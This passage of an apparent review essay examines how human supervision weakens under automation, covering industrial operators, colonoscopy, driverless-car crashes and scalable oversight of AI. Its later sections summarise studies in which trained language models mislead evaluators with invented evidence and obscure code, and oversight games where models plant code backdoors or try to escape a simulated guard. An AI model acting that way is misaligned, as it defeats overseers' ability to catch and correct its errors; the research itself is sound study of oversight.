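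Kaber and Endsley divided the work more finely in an experiment with 30 students. The students had to eliminate colored boxes before they reached the center of a screen. They couldn't eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy. The task involved monitoring the screen, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. The computer took over different parts of these four jobs at ten levels of automation. To simulate a failure, it also returned full control to the student for a minute at a time, without warning.

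Students dealt with the most boxes when they made the decisions and the computer helped carry them out. Performance dropped when the person and the computer generated strategies together, which suggests that sharing a task does not always keep people usefully involved. More boxes reached the center under fully manual control than at any other level of automation.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that having the computer carry out the actions helped most in normal operation but made recovery from failures worse. Awareness does not always fall when a machine takes over a task, however. People were more aware of the situation when the computer chose among the options for them, perhaps because this left them more time to look at the screen.

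These experiments are small. Each student completed only four ten-minute trials, so few can have tried any one of the ten levels. The students also played a simple game that they did not have years of experience with, and losing could not do any real damage.

### Lost practice

Some of the damage from automation lasts beyond the session. Bainbridge gave the example of a plant operator changing a process from one steady level to another. An experienced operator does this smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments. An inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly, so the process swings around the target.

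An operator's timing deteriorates without use, so an expert who spends years watching an automatic controller may become a beginner again. If the process starts to swing after the operator takes over, it is hard to tell whether the equipment is faulty or the operator has misjudged the adjustment. The extra corrections add to the operator's workload during an emergency.

Knowledge also fades when people seldom use it, and Bainbridge thought that classroom teaching without practice would leave operators with little they could understand or remember. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would lack those skills. Some operators seemed to feel this loss. At one plant, managers had to be present during the night shift because the staff would otherwise switch the process back to manual.

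A study of colonoscopies is the best-known recent evidence that AI might have this effect on experts. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) covered four clinics in Poland that had introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. It compared examinations that doctors performed without the system in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterward.

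A drop of six percentage points would matter a great deal to patients, but it is hard to be sure that AI caused it. The doctors were not randomly assigned to work with or without the system, so the patients, staffing or workload may have changed in the meantime. In the later period, doctors using the AI system found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was also a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Since the system was meant to help them find more, something else probably changed as well.

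Even if AI did cause the drop, three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become used to waiting for the system to mark a polyp and searched less actively when it was off. That would be a lapse of attention, which they could correct much faster than a lost skill. The study shows that the danger is plausible for experts who have done thousands of examinations. It does not show how fast their abilities decay or whether they return with practice.

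The effect could be greater on people who never learned to do the work unaided. An experienced programmer who has used an agent for a year can still draw on what they knew before, but someone who has used agents since their first job may have little such knowledge. Bainbridge raised this concern about the second generation of operators. It will take years to test, because programmers who have always worked with agents are only now starting their careers.

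### When the automation fails

The hardest cases go to a person who has stopped watching and is out of practice. Bainbridge pointed out that an operator usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, which calls for unusual actions and more skill than normal. The most successful automated systems rarely need help, so their operators get the least practice, and she wrote that these systems may need the greatest investment in training.

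Weaker supervision is more dangerous when people can't easily stop the process. Bainbridge suggested shutting a plant down automatically where that is simple and cheap, but an aircraft has to stay in the air while its crew works out what is wrong. Much of the work software agents do, such as changing a program, is easy to pause. An agent running a live payment system or transferring a company's data is harder to stop safely.

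*Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, found that as automation increased, routine performance improved and people's workload generally fell. But when the automation failed, performance and situation awareness were worse at higher levels of automation. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

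The losses seemed most likely once the machine went from analyzing information to selecting actions. This happens shortly before a tool becomes an agent, since a tool that recommends a decision has already selected an action, even if a person carries it out. Human supervision may therefore begin to weaken before a system has any autonomy.

Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the same trade-off in a realistic simulation of plant control and did not find it. They questioned whether designers could learn much about complex workplaces from simple laboratory tasks. If Jamieson and Skraaning are right, the evidence that more automation makes failures worse may not apply to such workplaces, because most of it comes from students playing short games.

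Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in 2020 that the plant study was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. They objected to the kind of automation it used and to its measure of situation awareness. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not have shown both sides of a trade-off, and it may have been too small to detect an effect. They added that the operators' own ratings supported the lumberjack effect.

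The criticism about size is strong, because a small study can miss a real effect. But Jamieson and Skraaning's more general doubt does not depend on their own data. In a separate exchange with Kaber, who had helped design the experiment with the colored boxes, they agreed with him that models based on how individuals process information may fail to describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the field should move away from artificial tasks.

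This disagreement matters less for AI agents than one might expect. Plant operators train for emergencies and work with colleagues and written procedures, any of which could protect them from the lumberjack effect. The typical user of a coding or browser agent has none of these, so laboratory studies of students may be a better guide to how such users behave than studies of professional operators.

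*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* (2012) used case studies to argue that the ironies Bainbridge described had persisted even as machines became faster and more reliable. Cloud computing had also added a new one. Computing resources had become so cheap that developers could bypass their company's procedures to get them, which could make the resulting systems less dependable. Because the cases came from published reports, they cannot show how common such problems are.

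### Where this risk peaks

*From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a review by Endsley, describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators know less about what is happening, and are less likely to be able to take over, as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable. Taken alone, this implies that human supervision weakens steadily and is weakest at the highest level of automation. An older scale by the aviation researcher Earl Wiener, which MITRE summarizes, also places boredom, complacency and loss of competence at that level. In much of this research, however, a person still monitors even "full" automation, so it belongs near the top of partial autonomy.

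Whether harm peaks depends on how much supervision weakens as errors become rarer. When the error rate halves, harm per action increases only if the supervisor misses more than twice as large a share of errors as before. A careful user who misses 10% of errors can easily start missing more than 20%. But once a supervisor misses over half of errors, that share cannot double again, so every further halving of the error rate reduces harm per action.

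The testers in Anthropic's study were well past that point, because they missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands. Removing them entirely would raise the share missed to 100%, which an agent could offset by issuing such commands 14% less often. But if a user who once missed 10% of errors comes to miss 86.4%, the agent's error rate must fall to less than an eighth of what it was to bring harm per action back to its former level.

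Complacency alone could thus make the rate of uncaught errors per action peak midway through automation, when supervisors pay little attention and the system has not yet improved enough to compensate. The peak may come fairly early, since the testers already missed most of the dangerous commands in Manual mode. It is less certain that the daily total of uncaught errors peaks at the same point, because an agent that does not wait for approval can take many more actions. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot or more serious than the earlier ones.

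Handover, by contrast, is hardest when a system almost never needs help, as in a Level 3 car, because the person then has the least practice and the least idea of what is happening. For this risk, the worst place to stop automating is the upper end of partial autonomy, just before the person's role disappears.

Lost practice follows neither pattern, because skills can continue to fade after people have stopped supervising altogether. This does no harm until a system breaks down or people want to do the work themselves again. It is a reason to worry about partial autonomy, because that is when the practice stops, but the consequences could be greater later.

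Automatic checking may weaken the link between autonomy and complacency, since the classifier's performance did not decline as the session went on. But people would then have to supervise a classifier that will usually be right, much like Bainbridge's operator with an alarm that has worked for years. This situation could last as long as somebody still has the job of noticing when the alarm fails.

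## What driving automation shows about the middle levels

Driving is the best field for checking whether risk peaks at the middle levels of autonomy. Assisted, supervised and driverless cars have all been on public roads for years, and crashes are easier to count than bad decisions by software agents. The comparison is still difficult because people use these systems on different roads and in different cars, and crash-reporting rules also differ.

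### What the driver has to do

At Level 2 on the SAE scale, the driver must watch the road constantly, because the car may give no warning when it meets something it cannot handle. At Level 3, the driver can stop watching in certain conditions until the car signals the driver to take over, so the car has to detect when it is nearing its limits early enough for the driver to respond. At Level 4, nobody has to supervise, but the car drives itself only under certain conditions, such as within a particular city.

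Level 3 cars are very rare, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a report from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers. Most of what researchers know about Level 3 handovers comes from driving simulators.

In a takeover, the driver has to perceive the alert or the hazard, work out what it means, choose a response, get their hands and feet into position, and brake or steer. UDV, the German insurers' research body, timed some of these steps with 60 people aged 20 to 76 and reported the results in *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*. After a drive with a high level of distraction, 90% of them had looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals within 6 to 7, and had switched the system off within 7 to 8. A car at 65 mph travels about 760 feet in eight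 seconds.

Average take-over times are much shorter. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier review of 25 studies in which the mean was 2.96 seconds. But a car that allowed only the average time would not give slower drivers enough. In their own analysis of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues found that times varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer.

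People took over more slowly when they were holding a device or looking away from the road. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when the alert made a sound or vibrated, and when they had already taken over once in the same experiment. That last result suggests that drivers of real Level 3 cars may be slower than those in the experiments, since they might go months between takeovers.

A long takeover is not always dangerous. The longest average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues mention, 19.8 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they presumably saw no reason to hurry. According to one earlier review that Zhang and colleagues discuss, less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, 10 seconds seems adequate. Almost all of these experiments used simulators, where drivers faced no risk of injury.

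### Waymo's decision to skip supervised driving

In the fall of 2012, Google's self-driving car project (later Waymo) lent its cars to employees from outside the project for the freeway part of their commute. According to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), the volunteers signed forms promising to pay attention all the time and knew they were on camera. One of them still turned around at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop. DSHR's Blog (2026) repeats two former Google engineers' account that employees climbed into the back seat and even out of an open window while the car was moving.

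John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, later said that a tester had fallen asleep, which ended the trial after a few weeks. Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech* quotes him as saying that the better the system became, the more likely people were to trust it too much. The company considered ways to keep drivers engaged. It also worried about how long they would need to take over, citing a government study in which some people took up to 17 seconds. It eventually decided to build cars that would need no human intervention.

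The episode fits the laboratory evidence on complacency, but it was a short trial with a few employees, and Waymo's account does not include the number of hazards they missed. Waymo had a commercial reason to tell the story, since its competitors were selling supervised systems. Waymo says it also wanted to serve people who cannot drive.

Waymo avoided selling supervised driving to the public, but it still went through a middle stage on its way to driverless cars, testing them with paid employees at the wheel instead of customers. In June 2018, one of its minivans crashed on a freeway after its only safety driver apparently dozed off about an hour into the trip, according to Quartz's *Waymo’s self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep*.

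### Crashes under supervision

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

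| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognizes an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
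| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | Car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

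Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the car did not alert her until the second was up, so the design relied on her noticing the danger herself. She had been streaming a television show and had looked down toward her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding and avoid the crash.

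In this situation, the supervised system was probably more dangerous than the ordinary Volvo it was built from. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, and its standard system avoided a collision in 17 of them with no help from the driver. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. Volvo ran this simulation itself and assumed perfect sensors, but when a British research center tested a standard car on a closed course, the car also avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

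Supervision failed in Uber's tests partly because the company had made it much weaker than it needed to be. Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, and it rarely reviewed the video from the cameras that filmed them. After the crash, it brought back the second operator, monitored operators' attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, put ordinary drivers in a similar position. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), examined 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 (*Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024). It set aside 489 because the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, the data were insufficient or the crash was unrelated to the investigation. In 211 of the remaining 467, the Tesla hit something ahead of it even though an attentive driver would have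 had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. In another 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.

The last 111 left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. Presumably some of these drivers thought the car was still steering. This confusion is specific to the middle levels, because it requires both a person and a machine that might be in control.

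Lack of time does not explain all of these crashes. In a group of earlier collisions, emergency vehicles were visible for an average of eight seconds before being hit, according to The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation*. In 11 crashes, the drivers took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds, even though the data indicated their hands were on the wheel.

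NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role. It concluded that the system encouraged confidence while doing too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to improve the warnings, and NHTSA then opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. These findings show how supervision fails but not how often, because NHTSA did not compare the number of crashes with the miles driven with Autopilot on.

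### Crash rates with partial automation

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organization of IIHS, compared insurance claims for cars with and without Level 2 systems. One of its early bulletins concluded that Nissan's system, ProPILOT Assist, seemed to be preventing crashes. But in the 2021 studies that IIHS (2024) summarizes, HLDI found no significant benefit from either Nissan's or BMW's system beyond that of features such as automatic emergency braking.

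Insurance claims do not show what type of road a crash happened on, and crash rates differ greatly between road types. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, notes that interstates carried 26% of the miles driven in the United States in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes. Their crash rate per mile was therefore about a third of the rate on other roads. If people used a system only on interstates, and somebody compared their crash rate with the rate on all other roads, the system would appear to prevent about two thirds of crashes even if it did nothing. Cicchino also cites a 2024 study by Goodall, who adjusted Tesla's published crash rates for the amount of freeway driving and found that the rates with and without Autopilot were closer than the company had reported.

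Cicchino avoided this problem by looking at police-reported crashes on interstates, freeways and expressways in 17 states. She limited the study to the types of crash that partial automation might prevent, and compared cars of the same make with different equipment. Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues with no crash avoidance features. Rogues with automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, but not ProPILOT Assist, had 54% fewer.

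The extra reduction was just as large on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely use ProPILOT Assist, so partial automation may not have caused it. Better headlights may explain some of it, since Nissan Rogues with the system were more likely to have them and the differences were greatest after dark. BMW's system had no significant effect on crashes in which a car left its lane.

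Neither analysis found that cars with partial automation crashed more than similar cars without it. This is only weak evidence against a large peak in risk at Level 2, because the researchers did not know whether the system was on at the time of a crash. If drivers used it for a fifth of their freeway miles and it raised the crash rate by half while on, the car's overall freeway crash rate would rise by only 10%, which a study could easily miss.

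### Crash rates without a driver

Waymo's driverless cars have a much clearer record, partly because Waymo publishes their mileage. Its figures, from its 170-million-mile update and its safety page with data through March 2026, can be compared with the independent analysis by IIHS.

| Produced by | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | Serious enough to report to police | 68% fewer |
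| IIHS | Same | Any injury | 81% fewer |
| Waymo | 170 million | Serious or fatal injury | 92% fewer |
| Waymo | 170 million | Any injury | 82% fewer |
| Waymo | About 221 million, through March 2026 | Serious or fatal injury | 94% fewer |
| Waymo | Same | Airbag deployment | 82% fewer |

IIHS compared Waymo with about 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places and years. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little. Waymo's benchmark is the average human crash rate in the areas where it operates.

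Serious crashes are rare even over 200 million miles. Waymo's 94% reduction corresponds to 47 fewer crashes, or about three where about 50 would have been expected. In Atlanta it had no serious crashes where about 1.2 would have been expected, according to a company statement in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). An average driver would have a roughly 30% chance of covering the same distance without a serious crash, so the Atlanta result is very weak evidence.

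Reporting rules distort the comparison in the other direction. People fail to report about half of all crashes, whereas companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage until the rules changed in 2025. IIHS researchers therefore reviewed 736 crashes on public roads involving several companies' automated cars, and judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% of them. Their judgments involved some guesswork, but they did not rely on Waymo to decide which crashes counted.

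Waymo's measured advantage also depends on which human drivers it is compared with. The human average may include people who are drunk, tired or in old cars without automatic braking. Automatic braking reduces rear-end crashes by up to half, according to research that Cicchino cites. Waymo's advantage would probably be smaller against a sober person in a new car, but these differences seem very unlikely to explain all of an 81% reduction in injury crashes.

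Waymo's results also cannot be generalized to all driverless cars. Cruise had 50 crashes serious enough to report and Zoox had 10, but neither published its mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for either. A company with a poor record has little reason to publish its mileage.

The data on robotaxis that carry a human safety monitor have the same gap. American companies do not have to report how many miles their automated cars drive, or whether a person was supervising. Of Waymo's 89 reportable crashes, 25 happened under human supervision, but IIHS gives no matching mileage. Without that mileage, nobody can tell from these figures whether Waymo's cars became safer or more dangerous when the company removed the human supervisor.

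### Whether the middle is worse

None of these studies follows similar cars on the same roads from assisted to supervised to driverless operation. Taken at face value, their results suggest that adding Level 2 automation to a car that already has emergency braking makes little difference to its crash rate, and that a good Level 4 system is much safer than the average human driver. Risk would then stay about the same through the middle levels of automation and fall at higher ones, without a peak.

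But Cicchino compared cars with Level 2 systems to similar cars of nearly the same age, while Waymo's comparison is with everybody on the road. There could also be an undetected peak in risk during the miles people drive with a Level 2 system on. At Level 3, where a driver may be reading when the car asks for help, there are too few cars to judge.

Driving provides better evidence that the middle levels of automation have their own kinds of failure than that they have a higher overall crash rate. The Tempe crash and the accidental disengagements in Teslas both involved confusion over whether the person or the machine was dealing with the danger. Driving also supports the least certain premise in the argument that risk peaks at the middle levels, which is that reliability eventually catches up. This took Waymo more than a decade, from the start of its project in 2009 to the public opening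 of its driverless service in 2020, and it happened only in selected cities.

### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

A person supervising a coding agent has much in common with the operator in Tempe. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. A user who has approved hundreds of harmless commands has just as little reason to expect the next one to be dangerous. The usual signs of attention are also unreliable, since a driver can hold the wheel without watching the road and a user can click "approve" without reading the command.

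Companies in both fields can make a similar mistake by omitting other protections because a person is supervising. Uber's system relied on the operator to handle emergencies while Volvo's automatic braking was off. A software company might skip automated tests because an employee approves every change, even if that employee no longer reads them.

Most AI agents are easier to pause than a car, so it usually does not matter whether a user needs three seconds or eight to take over. The user still has to work out what the agent has been doing, but can take as long as necessary.

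In other respects, driving is the easier case. The task stays much the same from day to day, and Waymo could limit its cars to a few cities until they had a long record there. A general-purpose agent may edit a spreadsheet in the morning and negotiate with a supplier in the afternoon, and its record on the first task is weak evidence of how it will do on the second. Many robotaxi trips also replace human-driven trips, so total harm falls if the cars crash less often than human drivers. Agents are more likely to add actions that nobody would otherwise have taken.

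Crashes are also hard to miss. Even with police reports to start from, researchers had to do a great deal of work to compare Waymo with human drivers. A security flaw in an agent's code may go unnoticed for months, and there is no standard human error rate to compare the agent's with.

Finally, a driver does not need to drive better than the car to see that it has made a mistake. Anybody watching the road in Tempe could have seen that the car should brake. But an AI agent may do work that its supervisor could not have done, and then even a supervisor who reads every line may approve a serious error.

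## Whether people can check the work of systems that outperform them

People can often check work they could not have done themselves. A passenger who can't fly a plane can still tell whether it landed at the right airport. Human judgment therefore won't necessarily fall behind as AI systems improve at programming, mathematics and research.

### When checking is easier than doing

Checking is easiest when someone can test the result quickly and completely. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can confirm in a few minutes that a finished grid is correct. Mathematical proofs can be like this too when written in a language such as Lean, whose software confirms that each step follows logically from earlier ones. A person can then rely on a proof without understanding it, as long as they understand the statement it proves.

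Checking is hardest when the results come late or never. An AI system might be better than any person at planning a ten-year research program, but nobody would know for years whether its plan was good, and even then they would not know how the alternatives would have turned out. In the meantime, a reviewer can only judge the argument for the plan, which takes much of the same expertise as writing the plan.

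Most work lies between these cases. A programmer can test a program in seconds, but the tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of. Checking that software is secure can be harder than breaking into it, because a reviewer has to rule out every weakness and an attacker needs only one. A system that outperforms people may therefore be easy to supervise at one task and almost impossible at another.

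Scalable oversight methods are meant to let weaker judges supervise stronger systems. They are hard to evaluate because, as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out, the tasks that need them are by definition ones that people struggle to judge, so people also struggle to tell whether the method has worked.

### Early experiments with weak judges

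Researchers can get around this problem by choosing tasks where experts know the answer but the supervisor does not. The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed this in 2021 and called it "sandwiching" because the AI system's ability lies between that of the supervisor and the experts. The supervisor tries to get reliable answers from the system without help from the experts, who mark the results at the end.

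*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a simple version of this experiment that used multiple-choice questions, with an answer key in place of the experts. Five people answered 100 exam questions, many of which required specialist knowledge. Another five answered 100 questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Both groups could question an AI assistant that knew a lot but often made mistakes. With its help they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant did alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it.

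The participants could therefore get better answers out of an unreliable system than it gave by itself. However, Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from the results for each task, because that person had done far better unaided than the others and better than the model. On the exam questions, the excluded person scored 84% without help, while the other four scored 57%. These exclusions were reasonable because the design requires supervisors who know less than the system, but they left only four people per task. The assistant also had no incentive to mislead anyone, and multiple-choice questions leave few ways to be wrong.

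*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) replaced the human supervisor with a small AI model. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the procedure, researchers first train the small model on correct answers. They then use its answers, mistakes included, to train a larger model. Finally, they train another copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could have done. The result is the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovers:

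performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the small supervisor scores 60%, the larger student 72% and a copy of the student trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered 12 of a possible 20 points, or 0.6. The student can outperform its supervisor because it may already have the ability from earlier training, so the supervisor's answers mainly show it what the task is. But it can also learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that the student did better on most of 22 language tasks when they changed the training to strengthen its confidence in its own predictions.

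Later work suggests that a weak supervisor can be useful but helps least when the gap between it and the student is largest. In experiments with image-recognition models, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the student recovered less of the gap as its supervisor fell further behind. A theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), identified the supervisor's quality as one of the main constraints and warned that a student trained for too long would start to reproduce the supervisor's errors.

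### Training that rewards persuasiveness

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second one rates highly. If people approve of wrong answers that look right, the first model may learn to give more of them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training can lead a model to mislead people even when no one is trying to make it deceptive. The researchers hired 35 people to judge answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each, and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge programs, with ten minutes for each. The table shows how often these evaluators accepted wrong work from a model before and after the training.

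| Task | Source of the training reward | Wrong work accepted before | Wrong work accepted after | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | Ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading questions | General ratings of chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

People approved of the trained models' work more often, but it was hardly any more accurate. In the first version of the reading task, evaluators judged 58.5% of the trained model's answers wrongly, whereas guessing at random between the two options would give an error rate of about 50%.

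Evaluators spent about as long on the trained models' work as on the original models', and for programs they spent slightly longer and wrote more tests, so carelessness does not explain the results. The trained models had become better at making bad work look good. They invented more plausible evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read. One such program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its error was easier to spot.

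Wen and colleagues also trained models to give correct answers rather than answers people approved of. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people much less often. This suggests that the problem comes from imperfect human ratings, and that developers can avoid much of it where they have a reliable automatic test of correctness.

The programming result is the weaker of the two. Its training reward came from two simple tests rather than human ratings. The researchers chose these tests because people in a pilot study had checked programs in a similar way, which came close to building in the weakness the researchers were looking for. The experiment also had only ten programmers, and the models were small even by 2024 standards. Still, the study identifies a cause of poor supervision other than complacency, one that more effort would not fix.

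### How success changes with the skill gap

To estimate how quickly supervision fails as the gap grows, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games against one another. One model, called the Guard, tries to catch or stop another, called Houdini, which tries to get away with something. Each model receives one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, using the Elo system from chess. The Guard's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two players' ratings:

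chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

The Guard wins half the time if the ratings are equal, 24% of the time if Houdini is 200 points ahead, and 9% of the time if Houdini is 400 points ahead.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, which they measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They assumed that a model needs some minimum ability to play a game at all, and that above this minimum, its rating in the game rises in a straight line with its general ability until it plays as well as anyone can. The slope shows how much an overseer or a system gains from being smarter, and it can differ between the two roles.

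In the game Backdoor Code, for example, Houdini gets a correct program and has to make it fail on one secret input while still passing its original tests. The Guard inspects the code five times, and the majority verdict counts. As models got smarter, they improved faster as Houdini than as the Guard. But smarter models did better as Houdini mainly because their sabotage worked more often. When it did work, they were no more likely than weaker models to hide it from the Guard.

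In the other three games, greater general ability helped the Guard more than Houdini. In one of them, a judge decided which side of a debate was right. Smarter judges did better on most of the question sets, while smarter debaters gained no advantage. Oversight therefore need not become less reliable when overseers and systems improve at the same rate. Oversight becomes difficult when a company wants to supervise its newest system with people or older models it already trusts.

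A possible solution is to bridge the gap in steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels and colleagues give an example in which Houdini, the overseen model, is 500 points ahead of the Guard, its overseer, in general ability and 300 points ahead in the game. Each point of general ability adds one point in the game for both roles. In a single step, the Guard has a 15% chance of success. With two steps, each Guard faces a Houdini 50 points ahead in the game and has a 43% chance, but both Guards have to succeed, so the overall chance rises only to 18%. With three steps, it falls to 16%.

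The main results are estimates of how often oversight with the best number of steps would succeed if the system were 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which side is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
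| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

The debate figure is much higher than the other three, but a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time. All four figures are extrapolated to a Houdini 400 points ahead of its Guard, because the strongest and weakest models in the experiments were only 274 points apart on Chatbot Arena. The models were acting out roles in short games, and all of them are now far behind the best systems. The precise percentages therefore mean little. The more useful findings are that the outcome depended heavily on the type of task and that adding intermediate overseers does not guarantee success.

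### What a person adds to a stronger system

If an AI system is better than its supervisor at a task, the supervisor's corrections may make its work worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of more than 100 experiments that measured the performance of people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the teams did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small difference.

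The average hid an important difference. When people were better than the AI system, working together improved on both, but when the AI system was better, adding a person made the results worse. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI system 73% and the team 69%. The AI system's help raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but they must also have rejected some of its correct answers for wrong ones of their own.

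Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, such as programs that classify images or predict risks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023, but a much larger analysis suggests that the loss persists with newer systems. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers used AI agents to find and summarize 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Teams of people and AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the smaller group of experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than whichever was better, the person or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations.

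Teams did better when the person and the AI system handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense, because a person who redoes the AI system's part has more chances to spoil it. The main comparison is also slightly biased against teams, because researchers choose the better of the person alone and the AI system alone after seeing the results, and chance makes that winner look slightly better than it is. AI agents did most of the work of the review, so errors may remain that the check of 30 papers at each stage did not reveal.

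People may still have reason to supervise stronger systems, because these experiments measured average performance and a supervisor may be there to prevent a rare disaster. The effect of supervision also depends on what the supervisor is allowed to do. A doctor who can replace an AI system's diagnosis with a worse one can lower its accuracy, whereas a user who can only block an agent's commands cannot make it do anything more dangerous than it proposed. Too many false alarms could still make the agent useless.

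### Reviewing AI-written code

Software companies now provide large-scale evidence of what happens when AI systems write faster than people can read. Programmers usually submit each change as a "pull request", which a colleague is supposed to review before it goes into the shared code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 their output had doubled, and about 90% of their pull requests were labelled as AI-written.

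The company now had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

With three times as many pull requests, a 21% share means people commented on roughly two thirds more of them than before. But the number that went through without any human comment roughly quadrupled.

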